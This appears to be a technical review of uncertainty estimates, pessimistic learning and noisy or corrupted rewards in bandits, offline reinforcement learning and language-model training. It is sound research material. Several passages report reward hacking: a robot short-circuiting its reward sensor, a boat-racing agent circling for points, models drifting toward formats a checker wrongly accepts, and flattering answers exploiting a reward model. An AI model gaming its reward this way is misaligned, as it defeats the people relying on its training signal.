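For one action, without the prior or regularisation, the best prediction for a given z is the average reward plus s₀ times the average of cᵢ · z. Its variance over z is about s₀²/n. The uncertainty therefore shrinks at the right rate, but its size depends on s₀, which the user sets, not on the actual noise. If s₀ is 0.1 and the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimated standard deviation of the prediction is a fifth of what it should be.

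### Bayesian last layers and gradient penalties

Another approach adapts the penalty for linear models. A Bayesian last layer treats the outputs of the network's last hidden layer as fixed features φ and applies Bayesian linear regression to the final weights. If the prior variance of each weight is 1 and the noise variance is σ², the epistemic variance of a prediction is

φᵀ ( I + Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ/σ² )⁻¹ φ

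This formula needs only one network, and its uncertainty estimate shrinks with data, but it ignores uncertainty about the features. Suppose a network trained on sports and cooking readers gives gardening readers almost the same features as cooking readers. The formula then assigns gardening readers about as little uncertainty as cooking readers, though the record contains no gardening readers.

The Laplace approximation can cover more of the network. It assumes that the posterior is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with a width set by the curvature of the training loss. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data determines that weight well. The method only works if the loss is the negative log-probability of the weights given the data, up to a constant. Multiplying a loss by ten leaves the best weights unchanged but divides the estimated variance by ten. For this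 reason, Bui and colleagues object to using the ordinary training loss of diffusion models, which generate actions by removing noise from random inputs step by step. They instead use the loss that trains the policy, and describe the result as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Neural Contextual Bandits*, base an LCB rule on the gradients of the whole network. Their method, NeuraLCB, picks the action with the highest

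q̂(x,a) − β · √( g(x,a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ g(x,a) )

Here g(x,a) lists how much the prediction would change if each weight changed slightly, scaled by the network's width. The matrix Λ records which combinations of weights the logged rows have tested. The penalty is large when a prediction depends on combinations that few rows have tested. The theoretical version works through the record once:

1. Start with random weights and set Λ to λ times the identity matrix.
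2. For the next row, store the policy that picks the highest score under the current network.
3. Add ggᵀ to Λ for the logged context and action.
4. Take one gradient step to reduce the squared error on that row, with a penalty for moving far from the starting weights.
5. After the last row, return one of the stored policies at random.

Nguyen-Tang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most of order κ√(d̃/n), up to logarithmic factors. The coefficient κ bounds how much more often the best policy takes an action than the logging policy did, so the logged data need to cover only the best policy's actions. The effective dimension d̃ measures how many directions the gradients vary in. It is at least 1 in this simplified form and can be far smaller than the number of weights. The bound holds even if the logging policy changes as it learns from earlier rows.

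The theorem requires the network's width to be much larger than the number of rows in the record, but the experiments used small networks. The synthetic tests had up to 10,000 rows and a network of width 20, which has about 420 weights. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues also kept only the diagonal of Λ to save computation. This discards the information about which features appeared together, which can make the penalty far too small. In the earlier example, the site has only shown videos and discounts together, with 1,000 showings of the combined ad and 1,000 of a plain one. In a linear model with λ = 0.1, the square root in the penalty for an ad with only a video is 2.24 with the full matrix but 0.04 with the diagonal.

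In the experiments, NeuraLCB had lower regret than the five other methods on three synthetic reward functions and four public datasets, though a greedy rule did about as well on one of the functions. The greedy rule used the same network and training without the penalty, and it did much worse on the public datasets. This is good evidence that the penalty helped, with two reservations. First, the logging policy chose the best action at least 90% of the time, which favours cautious methods, and none of the compared methods simply copied the log. Second, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues tried six penalty sizes for NeuraLCB, a form of tuning the greedy rule didn't have.

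Like Hoeffding's penalty, this one depends on coverage and not on how noisy an action's rewards are.

### Caution about ignorance: ERSAC

These estimates matter more in sequential problems, where an action also affects the next situation, or state. A network called a critic estimates the value Q(s,a) of taking action a in state s, including later rewards. A second network, the actor, is the policy. The critic learns from targets of the form

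r + γ · Q(s′,a′)

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the actor would take there, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. If the critic overrates an action in s′, the actor tends to pick it, and the error enters the target for s. The optimizer's curse can thus affect every step.

The earlier method SAC-N trains N critics and scores each action by the lowest value any of them gives it. Chenreddy and Delage generalise this as ERSAC, which builds a set of plausible value lists, each with one value per action. ERSAC computes a policy's average value under each list and uses the lowest average as the policy's score. If the set is a box, so that one list can give every action its lowest value, ERSAC becomes SAC-N.

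Suppose one critic values two actions at 10 and 4, and another values them at 4 and 10. A policy that picks each action half the time is worth 7 according to either critic. The box combines the two lowest values and scores the policy at 4, although neither critic supports that score. The convex hull, a tighter set that contains only the critics' lists and mixtures of them, gives 7. A third option, an ellipsoid, scores a policy π at

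π · μ̂ − ρ · √( πᵀ Σ̂ π )

where μ̂ is the critics' average, Σ̂ is their covariance and ρ sets the amount of caution. In this example the two errors cancel, so the ellipsoid also gives 7. For a policy that always picks one action, the formula is an ordinary lower confidence bound.

Chenreddy and Delage tested the methods on logs from three kinds of policy that handle risk differently. The table averages over the three kinds of log. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches the best policy in the first two tasks and a trained risk-neutral policy in the last two. The ellipsoid covers 90% of the critics.

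| Task | Logging policy | SAC-N, smallest log | Ellipsoid, smallest log | SAC-N, largest log | Ellipsoid, largest log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | 93 | 84 | 90 | 97 | 97 |
| RiverSwim | 5 | 47 | 60 | 99 | 100 |
| CartPole | 90 | 76 | 79 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander | 89 | 69 | 97 | 98 | 104 |

The ellipsoid helped most on small logs, especially in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. As expected from a penalty on ignorance, the advantage mostly disappeared as the logs grew. But on the smallest logs for machine replacement and CartPole, both methods did worse than the policy that produced the data.

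The epinet version did about as well as the ellipsoid built from an ensemble of critics and was much faster. On LunarLander, it took 0.10 seconds per training pass, compared with 0.35 for SAC-N and 0.56 for the ensemble version of the ellipsoid. On five Atari games, the epinet version had the highest average score in two and was close to the highest in the other three. With only three runs per game, these differences are too small to rank it against the best older methods.

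Chenreddy and Delage criticise ensembles for often conflating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. But the ellipsoid in the table also uses an ensemble, so its advantage over SAC-N probably comes from the shape of the set, not from separating the two kinds of uncertainty more cleanly. Chenreddy and Delage also point out that the critics all learn from the same targets and could converge to a single answer. Early stopping, fixed priors or some other regularisation is needed to preserve their disagreement, so the amount of disagreement depends partly on these settings.

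### Penalising noise to curb overestimation: Stochastic Actor-Critic

Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, penalises aleatoric uncertainty instead. The method, STAC, has a single critic that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for the target. Without a term that rewards varied actions, the target becomes

r + γ · ( μ(s′,a′) − β · s(s′,a′) )

The actor also chooses actions by μ − βs. Most distributional methods for risk-averse learning model the spread of the whole return and apply caution only to the actor, whereas STAC models the spread over one step and applies caution to both the actor and the critic.

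STAC's aim differs from ERSAC's because STAC learns online. An ERSAC learner can't check an unfamiliar action, so it avoids actions whose values are uncertain. Özalp argues that an online learner should try unfamiliar actions, and that a penalty on epistemic uncertainty discourages this. STAC's penalty is instead meant to keep the critic's values from rising too high while the learner continues to explore.

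The theoretical argument for STAC bounds the overestimate by a multiple of the largest predicted variance in the next state, for a policy that could respond to each random draw from the critic's distribution. A policy that responds only to averages doesn't exploit noise like this. The first arm's average, for instance, is accurate to about 0.005 despite its noisy rewards, so there is almost no overestimate to correct. Noise raises the estimates only if some of it remains in the averages when the policy picks the highest one. This can easily happen in STAC's setting, where the critic's targets change throughout training.

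Özalp compared STAC with three other methods on nine simulated control tasks, with five runs each. STAC had the highest final score on four tasks. Another method, ESTAC, also modelled one-step noise but used the lower of two critics' estimates instead of the noise penalty. STAC outscored ESTAC on eight of the nine tasks. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, STAC scored 3,364 and ESTAC scored 944. However, Özalp chose the penalty and dropout settings that gave STAC its best performance on each task, while the other methods ran without dropout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing epistemic caution with aleatoric caution.

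The best penalty also varied greatly between tasks. Raising β from 0 to 0.5 improved the Hopper score from 1,132 to 3,364 but lowered the LunarLander score from 266 to −78. Özalp calls this sensitivity the method's major bottleneck.

The penalty also makes the learner risk-averse. In a navigation test, the shortest route crossed a danger zone where the agent occasionally lost 10 points. A risk-neutral agent should take that route, but the agent increasingly went around the zone as β rose. There was only one run per value of β, but the result is what the formula implies. In the two-arm example, a learner that maximises μ − βs picks the better arm when β is 0.125. When β is 0.25, it scores that arm at 0.48 and picks the one whose reward is always 0.5.

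### What counts as noise

Researchers use "aleatoric" for several different quantities. Özalp applies it to variation in the critic's training targets, even when the simulated world is deterministic. The targets vary because the policy changes and the critic makes small errors, so the critic trains on noisy targets even though none of the noise comes from the environment. Bui and colleagues call a policy's learned variance aleatoric, but this is variance in the actions the policy picks, not in their rewards.

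In *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025) use "aleatoric" to describe how much total rewards vary between logged runs. Their method switches between a policy trained to maximise reward and one trained to copy the log. It penalises disagreement among critics, but the penalty is smaller when logged returns vary more, because they take this variation as a sign of diverse data. Suppose half the logged runs of a deterministic game come from a policy that always scores 0, and half from one that always scores 100. Their measure is then 0.5, the highest possible value for scores in this range, although the game has no noise.

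These differences are partly a matter of wording, but the split between noise and ignorance also depends on the model and the recorded features. In the earlier example of morning and evening visitors, the clicks looked random only because the site didn't record the hour.

Both kinds of uncertainty therefore depend on the recorded data and the model as well as the world, but a learner can still use the distinction to choose a policy. No policy can respond to the hour if the site doesn't record it, so treating the difference as noise is correct for this decision. When the site records the hour but the model is too simple to use it, calling the difference noise hides an error that a better model would remove.

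Even with a correct model, the estimates of noise and ignorance don't change independently. In the first section's table of ads, the noise estimate changed as data came in, although the true noise did not. The same problem occurs in a network trained on a few rows per action, where errors in the predicted mean can also affect the predicted variance.

Charpentier and colleagues propose to judge the estimates by how they behave. Epistemic uncertainty should be higher in environments very different from the training environment. A learner that samples from its epistemic uncertainty, as Thompson sampling does, should also learn faster and cope better with new environments than one that samples from predicted noise. With the two arms, a learner that drew one random reward from each arm's distribution and picked the higher would choose the better arm only 60% of the time, however much data it had,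 while Thompson sampling would eventually choose it almost every time.

Charpentier and colleagues summarise how four kinds of network perform on these criteria, including the requirement that uncertainty shrinks with data. They credit dropout and ensembles with useful sampling, but not with reliable shrinkage or detection of unfamiliar inputs. They credit deep kernel learning, which applies a Gaussian process to a network's features, only with detecting unfamiliar inputs. In their summary, evidential networks, which output the parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances, satisfy every criterion.

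An estimate can satisfy these criteria and still be the wrong size for a confidence bound. A more direct test would vary the noise and the number of rows separately in simulated data. Suppose two actions have noise with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. Their epistemic standard deviations should be about 0.01 and 0.05 after 100 rows each, and about 0.001 and 0.005 after 10,000. NeuraLCB's penalty would fall with more rows but would be the same for both actions if their gradients matched. The uncertainty from an epinet with a single setting of s₀ would behave the same way. The ERSAC experiments on the four tasks in the table varied the size of the log and the policy that produced it but not the reward noise, so they don't test whether its uncertainty is the right size when some actions are noisier than others.

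## Rewards that are wrong on average

More data can't correct an error that shifts the average reward, as the example of lost clicks in the first section showed. Such an error is most likely to harm the learned policy when it affects some actions more than others.

### Flipped rewards

Take a reward that is either 0 or 1. Let e0 be the probability that the log shows a 1 when the true reward is 0, as when a bot clicks an ad, and let e1 be the probability that it shows a 0 when the true reward is 1, as when the software drops a click. An action with expected reward q then has an observed mean of

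(1 − q)·e0 + q·(1 − e1) = e0 + (1 − e0 − e1)·q

If both rates are the same for every action and add up to less than 1, the observed mean rises with q, so the best action still has the highest observed mean. But the gap between any two actions' means is multiplied by 1 − e0 − e1. If both rates are 20%, a true gap of 0.1 becomes 0.06. For success rates near one half, the variance of a single reward stays near 0.25, so the learner needs (0.1/0.06)², or about 2.8, times as many rows to rank the actions as reliably as it could with correct rewards.

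Noise does more harm when rewards are rare, because false successes then add variance as well as shrinking the gap. With the same flip rates, two ads with click rates of 5% and 6% have observed rates of 23% and 23.6%, and telling them apart takes nearly ten times as many rows as with clean data. If the two flip rates add up to 1, the log contains no information about q, and if they add up to more than 1, the ranking reverses.

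With more than two reward levels, equal error rates no longer guarantee the right ranking. Suppose ad A earns $1 from every visitor, and ad B earns $3 from half and nothing from the rest, an average of $1.50. If the software records half of all $3 sales as $0, B's observed average falls to $0.75 and A looks better, even though the same fault applies to both ads. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) models such errors for continuous rewards and notes that they can change which policy is best. Its model divides the reward range into equal intervals and sets a probability for a reward moving from any interval to any other.

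### A reversal that more data makes worse

Yes-or-no rewards can also reverse a ranking if the flip rates differ between actions. Suppose action A has an expected reward of 0.6, but the log loses 30% of its successes. Action B has an expected reward of 0.5, and the log turns 20% of its failures into successes. Their observed means are

A: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

B: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60

With ten rows for each action, the greedy rule has about a 20% chance of picking A, the better action, because of random noise. With 100 rows each, the chance falls to about 0.5%, and with 1,000 it is practically zero.

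A confidence bound doesn't correct this error. With 10,000 rows each for A and B and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's penalty is about 0.015, so the intervals are roughly 0.405 to 0.435 for A and 0.585 to 0.615 for B. Neither contains the true value. The LCB guarantee requires each average to be within its penalty of the true value, so it doesn't apply here.

If the site knows that an action's observed mean is off by at most V(a), it can add V(a) to the penalty. The same proof then bounds the regret by 2b(a*) + 2V(a*), but the second term does not shrink as the log grows. In this example, the smallest valid values of V are 0.18 for A and 0.10 for B, so the lower bounds approach 0.24 and 0.50. The larger penalty makes the guarantee true again, but the learner still picks B and loses 0.1 per choice because it has only the size of each error, not its direction.

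### Correcting the reward

A site that knows the flip rates can do better by solving the formula for the observed mean for q. This gives a corrected reward for each row:

(observed reward − e0) / (1 − e0 − e1)

The corrected reward has an average of q. In the reversed example, A's corrected mean is 0.42/0.7 = 0.6 and B's is (0.60 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5, so A correctly ranks above B again. Wang and colleagues call the corrected reward a surrogate reward and adapt it from earlier work on classification with wrong labels.

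For more than two reward levels, the correction uses a matrix C of error probabilities, with one row for each true level and one column for each observed level. If C is invertible, the corrected values are C⁻¹R, where R is the vector of true levels. In the example with lost $3 sales, the correction counts each recorded $3 as $6, which restores B's average of $1.50.

The correction divides the observed variance by (1 − e0 − e1)², which increases it. With flip rates of 20% and q = 0.5, a recorded success counts as 1.33 and a recorded failure as −0.33, and the variance rises from 0.25 to 0.69, the same factor of 2.8 as before. The correction removes the bias but can't restore information that the flips destroyed. When every action has the same flip rates, it doesn't change the greedy rule's choice, because it shifts and scales every average in the same way. It is useful when the rates differ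 between actions, or when the learner has to compare the reward with something else, such as the cost of an ad.

Wang and colleagues prove a matching result for problems where actions affect later situations. Their bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of at most order 1/det(C)². With two reward levels, det(C) = 1 − e0 − e1.

In such problems, even a constant shift in the reward can change the best policy. In CartPole, a simulated game of balancing a pole on a cart, the learner gets +1 for every step until the pole falls or the game reaches 200 steps. If more than half of these rewards flip to −1, the average reward per step is negative, so dropping the pole quickly looks like the best strategy. This may explain why DQN, a standard deep learning method, scored 17 with noisy rewards and 186 with corrected ones at the highest of the three noise levels that Wang and colleagues tabulate.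 When they averaged recent rewards without removing the bias, the learners generally didn't find the best policy.

### Where the flip rates come from

The correction requires flip rates, which can't be estimated from a click log alone. A log would show a 42% click rate if it accurately recorded an ad with a 42% click rate, or if it lost 30% of the clicks on an ad with a 60% click rate.

Wang and colleagues estimate the error rates only when the true reward is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. For each pair of situation and action, their method takes the most frequent observed reward as the true one and counts how often other values appear. If an action is recorded as succeeding in 80 of 100 tries in the same situation, its true reward is probably 1, and the other 20 records are errors. The method fails if errors outnumber correct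 records.

On five Atari games at a medium noise level, correcting rewards with known noise rates raised the total score by 120% over uncorrected rewards, and correcting with estimated rates raised it by 81%. In Seaquest, however, correcting with estimated rates lowered the score from 409 to 262. Each method had only three trained policies per game, so differences in single games are weak evidence.

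For random rewards such as clicks, a site would need an outside check, for example a sample of visits that also have a second, reliable record. The estimates don't have to be perfect. In the reversed example, A's true loss rate is 30%, but if B's estimated rates are correct, A still ranks above B as long as the site estimates A's loss rate at more than 16%.

### Tampering by an adversary

An attacker can choose which rewards to change, so there may be no stable flip rate to estimate. The log-sum-exponential estimator of Behnamnia and colleagues handles heavy-tailed rewards by limiting the effect of extreme values, but this doesn't help with false clicks, which look the same as real ones.

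A limit on the number of altered rows is more useful. Suppose the attacker can change at most k of the logged rewards, each between 0 and 1, but not the actions. This moves an action's average by at most k/n(a), where n(a) is its number of rows. Adding k/n(a) to the LCB penalty gives

regret ≤ 2b(a*) + 2k/n(a*)

In the example of one well-tested ad and 20 rarely shown ones, an attacker who can alter k = 100 rows could give every rare ad a perfect record. The LCB rule would still pick the well-tested ad, and its guarantee would weaken only from 3.7 to 5.7 percentage points. The guarantee is weak if the best action is rare or the attacker can alter a fixed share ε of a growing log. The best action has about N/C* of the N rows, so the extra term in the guarantee is about 2εC*, which more data doesn't reduce. With 1% of the rows altered and C* = 20, this term is 0.4, or 40 percentage points.

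Learners that gather their own data can be easier to mislead, because early tampering changes which data they collect. In the earlier example of two new ads, A has a click rate of 50% and B has 60%. If an attacker deletes every click on B, UCB1 shows B only when B's bonus, √(2 ln t/n), exceeds about 0.5, which happens about 8 ln t times in t visits. Over a million visitors, UCB1 shows B about 110 times, so the attacker deletes only about 66 clicks but causes the site to lose about 100,000 clicks.

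### When no amount of observation is enough

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a harder case, in which the error is the same every time the agent is in a given situation, so repeating the observation doesn't help. One example is a house robot that gets the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because water short-circuits its reward sensor. Another is a program trained on a boat racing game that earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race.

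Without any assumption about the errors, no learner can have a worst-case regret below half that of the worst possible learner. The proof pairs each problem with a mirror image that produces the same observations. In a two-action version, the log shows average rewards of 0.42 for A and 0.60 for B. The log may be accurate, or it may have reversed every reward, in which case the true values are 0.58 and 0.40. Always picking A has a regret of 0.18 if the log is accurate, and always picking B has the same regret if the rewards were reversed. Flipping a coin has an expected regret of 0.09 in both cases, which is half the worst regret and the lowest that any learner can guarantee.

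Mild assumptions don't prevent this. Everitt and colleagues consider problems in which the learner can reach every state and stay there, most states have a decent reward, and as few as two states have wrong readings. They construct a set of such problems with n states of unknown reliability, where the long-run regret per step can reach 1 − 1/n, or 0.9 with ten states. In these problems, the state with the best reading may actually be the worst, and the one with the worst reading the best.

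This result applies both to a Bayesian learner that knows the readings may be wrong and to one that assumes they are right. But it is a worst-case result, and a Bayesian learner with an accurate prior would still do as well as possible on average over the problems the prior describes.

Everitt and colleagues favour letting the learner check the reward of one state from other states, for instance through a supervisor's evaluation of a situation the learner isn't currently in. If at most q states give wrong readings, checking each state from more than 2q states is enough, because most of the readings must be right. Checking it from one state known to be reliable is also enough. A website could compare its click log with separate counts from an advertiser and a payment provider. If at most one of the three is wrong, any two that agree are right.

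This works only if the errors depend on where the reading comes from and not on what it describes. If all three systems count the same bots as customers, they will all give the same wrong number. Everitt and colleagues also suggest choosing at random among many states with high observed rewards instead of always taking the highest. If 100 states look good and two of them have faulty sensors, a random choice picks a faulty one 2% of the time, while the highest reading may well come from a faulty sensor.

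### Good policies from the wrong rewards

Offline learners sometimes do well even when the rewards are useless. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard logs with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained ordinary offline methods on the altered logs and scored the policies by the true rewards.

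The table shows average scores for one pessimistic method, ATAC, on three logs from Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. A score of 100 corresponds to an expert policy. The imitation column shows scores for a policy trained only to copy the log.

| Source of the log | Logged behaviour | Imitation | True rewards | Zero rewards | Random rewards | Negated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
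| Medium-quality policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Many different policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |

On the first two logs, ATAC did better with any of the wrong rewards than with the true ones. Li and colleagues explain that a pessimistic learner assigns low values to situations the log doesn't cover, so it chooses actions that keep it in covered situations for a long time. They add that a Hopper run ends when the robot falls, so the long runs in these logs are mostly the good ones. Staying in covered situations therefore keeps the robot upright, whatever the rewards are.

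A sufficiently pessimistic learner provably comes close to maximising the logged reward among policies that stay within the situations and actions in the log. If every such policy is nearly optimal under the true reward, any logged reward leads to a good policy. If only some are, the logged reward has to distinguish the good ones from the rest.

The LCB rule shows a simple form of the same effect in bandits, which have no later situations. If every logged reward is zero, the rule picks the action with the most rows, because that action has the smallest penalty. For the same reason, it picked the well-tested ad among the 21 regardless of how many clicks each ad got. This helps only if the actions with the most rows are good.

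The robot experiments don't isolate the effect perfectly. In the Hopper experiments with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also removed the falls from the logs, which already gives the learner some information about what to avoid. Removing the falls while keeping the true rewards raised the score on the random policy's log from 5.6 to 18.8, so much of the improvement on that log had little to do with the rewards. They also chose the strength of the pessimism separately for each log and reward, from four settings, by testing the policies in the simulator with the true rewards, which a user with only wrong rewards couldn't do.

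The effect also disappears when the log doesn't favour good behaviour. In HalfCheetah, a running task in which every run has the same length, policies trained on wrong rewards in most cases did no better than the logged behaviour or an imitation of it. On a HalfCheetah log that mixed medium and expert runs, the CQL method scored 75 with the true rewards and 42 with the negated ones. The third row of the Hopper table shows a similar loss. A log from many policies contains several ways of staying upright, and the learner needs correct rewards to find the best one. Diverse data, which usually helps an offline learner, can therefore make the learner more sensitive to reward errors.

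These results show that a high benchmark score doesn't prove that a method learned from the rewards. Li and colleagues recommend also training each method on wrong rewards as a control. They also warn that a pessimistic learner can pick up social biases in the logged decisions, and that relabelling the rewards may not remove them.

### Automatic checkers and language models

Language models are often trained with the same kind of yes-or-no reward. The model writes several answers to a maths or programming problem, and a program checks each one. In the flip model, e0 is the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers, and e1 is the rate at which it rejects right ones.

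Many training methods compare each answer with the others in its group. In *RLNVR*, a paper on training language models with unverified rewards, Krishnan and Evans (2025) describe a common version, which subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Write p for the share of answers that are correct and m = e0 + (1 − e0 − e1)p for the share that the checker accepts. In a large group, the average difference between the scores of right and wrong answers is then

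(1 − e0 − e1) / √( m(1 − m) )

The table gives this difference for an easier problem and a hard one, before any limit on extreme scores.

| Checker | Half of answers correct | 5% of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 2.00 | 4.59 |
| Rejects 20% of right answers | 1.63 | 4.08 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers | 1.63 | 1.87 |
| Both errors | 1.20 | 1.43 |

Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones do equal harm when half the answers are correct, but on hard problems accepting wrong answers is much worse. If 5% of answers are correct and the checker accepts 20% of the wrong ones, about four fifths of the accepted answers are wrong. A checker that only rejects some right answers leaves fewer examples to learn from, but those it accepts are still right.

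All this assumes that the errors are random. If a checker always accepts answers in a certain format, wrong answers in that format get a higher average reward than right answers that the checker sometimes rejects. Further training then moves the model towards that format, as in the reversal of A and B. The flip rates can also change during training, because the model produces more of whatever the checker wrongly accepts.

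A checker that accepts answers at random has e0 + e1 = 1, so the difference in the formula is zero. If a model still improves with such rewards, the improvement must come from something else, such as a training procedure that strengthens answers the model already tends to give. This resembles the Hopper result, and the same control is useful. Gains from a noisy checker are more convincing if they are reported alongside results from random rewards with the same model and problems.

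### Learning from social media reactions

Some tasks have no checker. Krishnan and Evans trained a model to write social media posts about news articles, using reactions on Bluesky as the reward. They describe such rewards as unverified, noisy, biased and open to manipulation. A post may get few likes because it is bad or because its author has few followers.

Their first correction subtracts the author's average engagement over the last five posts with links. This removes fixed differences between authors, but an average of five posts is noisy. If an author's last five posts got 10, 10, 10, 10 and 510 likes, the baseline is 110, and a new post with 30 likes scores −80 although it did better than four of the five. Authors with no history get a baseline of zero, so nothing is subtracted from their likes. Subtraction also doesn't correct for scale. A popular author who goes from 1,000 likes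 to 1,100 gains 100 points, while one who doubles from 10 to 20 gains only 10.

Nobody has reacted to a newly generated post, so the system also has to estimate its reward. It compares the new text with each past post and uses the highest value of

similarity × success score

where the success scores run from 0 for the least successful past post to 1 for the most successful. One viral post can dominate this scale. If three past posts score 0, 20 and 500 points above their baselines, their success scores are 0, 0.04 and 1. A new post with a similarity of 0.3 to the viral one then earns 0.3, while an exact copy of the second post earns about 0.04. Taking the maximum also favours past posts that succeeded by luck, which is the optimizer's curse again. The system penalises repetition and copying, but the reward still measures resemblance to past successes, not whether readers would like the new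 post.

Krishnan and Evans report better content and more stable training but leave a comprehensive evaluation to future work. A convincing test would involve showing the new posts to real readers, because a higher estimated reward could just mean that the model has learned to imitate a few viral posts.

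## Rewards learned from human judgements

Many prompts have no automatic checker and no stream of likes, so developers of language models often pay people to say which of two answers is better. They fit a reward model to these comparisons and then train the language model to write answers that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats this as an offline contextual bandit in which the prompt is the context and the answer is the action, but the logged data contain comparisons instead of rewards. The data also cover a tiny share of the possible actions, because a language model can write a practically unlimited number of answers, while a site has only a few dozen ads.

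### From comparisons to scores

A reward model gives every answer a score r that depends on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model links these scores to comparisons. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores for the same prompt matter, so adding 10 to all of them changes nothing.

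Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer A. The formula then gives a reward gap of r_A − r_B = ln(60/40), or 0.41. If 75 had preferred A, the gap would be 1.10, and if 95 had, it would be 2.94. The more annotators disagree, the smaller the gap. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at only 60–75%, so many gaps are probably small.

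Disagreement between annotators is reward noise, while having few comparisons of a kind of answer leaves epistemic uncertainty. If M annotators compare two answers and a share p prefers A, the estimated gap has a typical error of about

1 / √( M · p(1−p) )

If A gets 300 of 500 votes, the score gap is 0.41 with an error of 0.09, while 3 of 5 votes gives the same gap with an error of about 0.9. If all five annotators had preferred A, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, so training would have to limit the scores in some way, and the gap would depend mostly on that limit.

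A single score per answer doesn't distinguish disagreement among annotators from a lack of data. Two answers may have equal scores because annotators find them equally good, because half strongly prefer one and half the other, or because the data contain nothing like either answer. The model predicts an even split in all three cases. Collecting more comparisons would help only in the third. In the second, recording who the annotators were would help, because a model could then learn which people prefer which answer.

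### Choosing the best of n answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. The optimizer's curse applies to these scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case. If the score r̂ is the true reward r plus an independent Gaussian error e with mean zero, and the true reward is also Gaussian with mean m, then

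E[r | r̂] = m + (r̂ − m) · Var(r) / (Var(r) + Var(e))

If a reward model's score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with variance 1, then on average half of a high score's lead over the mean is real. The highest-scoring of 10 answers scores 2.2 above the mean on average, but its true reward is only 1.1 above. For the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, these figures are 4.6 and 2.3. The overestimate grows with the number of answers, but so does the expected true reward, so choosing from more answers does no harm on average when the errors are like these.

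A reward model can do harm if it makes very large errors on a few answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 uses a flattering format that earns it a score of 8, although its true reward is −2. The table compares the results with and without this flaw.

| Answers written | Chance that one has the format | Average score of the winner | True reward | True reward without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.2 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
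| 100 | 10% | 4.0 | 1.41 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.7 | −0.42 | 2.29 |

Over-optimization occurs when the learned reward score keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall, so someone watching only the score would miss the decline.

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of it. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which the researchers trained smaller reward models. They then optimised against the small models and tracked the gold score. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence D, which grows as a policy's answers become less like those of the reference model it started from. For best-of-n sampling,

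D = ln n − (n−1)/n

which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Writing d for √D, they found that the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. They chose its form using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and so a later peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

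Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, as in the flattering-format example. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same score, so D is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

### How much more data helps

More comparisons improve the reward model, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the gain over the reference model. They assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and a learner has no way to rank the rest. If a share u of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

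σ · √( 2 · min{ D, ln(1 + 2uM) } )

The first term in the minimum is the limit set by divergence from the reference model, and the second is set by the data. With u = 1, the data limit is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%. Once D exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model cannot raise the ceiling. The share u is hard to know in practice, so the formula is more useful for its growth rate than for setting an exact limit on D.

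Aouad and colleagues also prove that a learner can come within a constant factor of this ceiling if it scores answers by their posterior means. Posterior means avoid the optimizer's curse, so a learner that uses them never over-optimizes. Over-optimization happens with real reward models because their scores are not accurate posterior means.

In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, which were used to train reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold score over all values of n up to 8,192 closely followed √(ln M). For the smallest model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for ln M and 80.3% for √M. The first two fits are too close to show which curve describes that model better.

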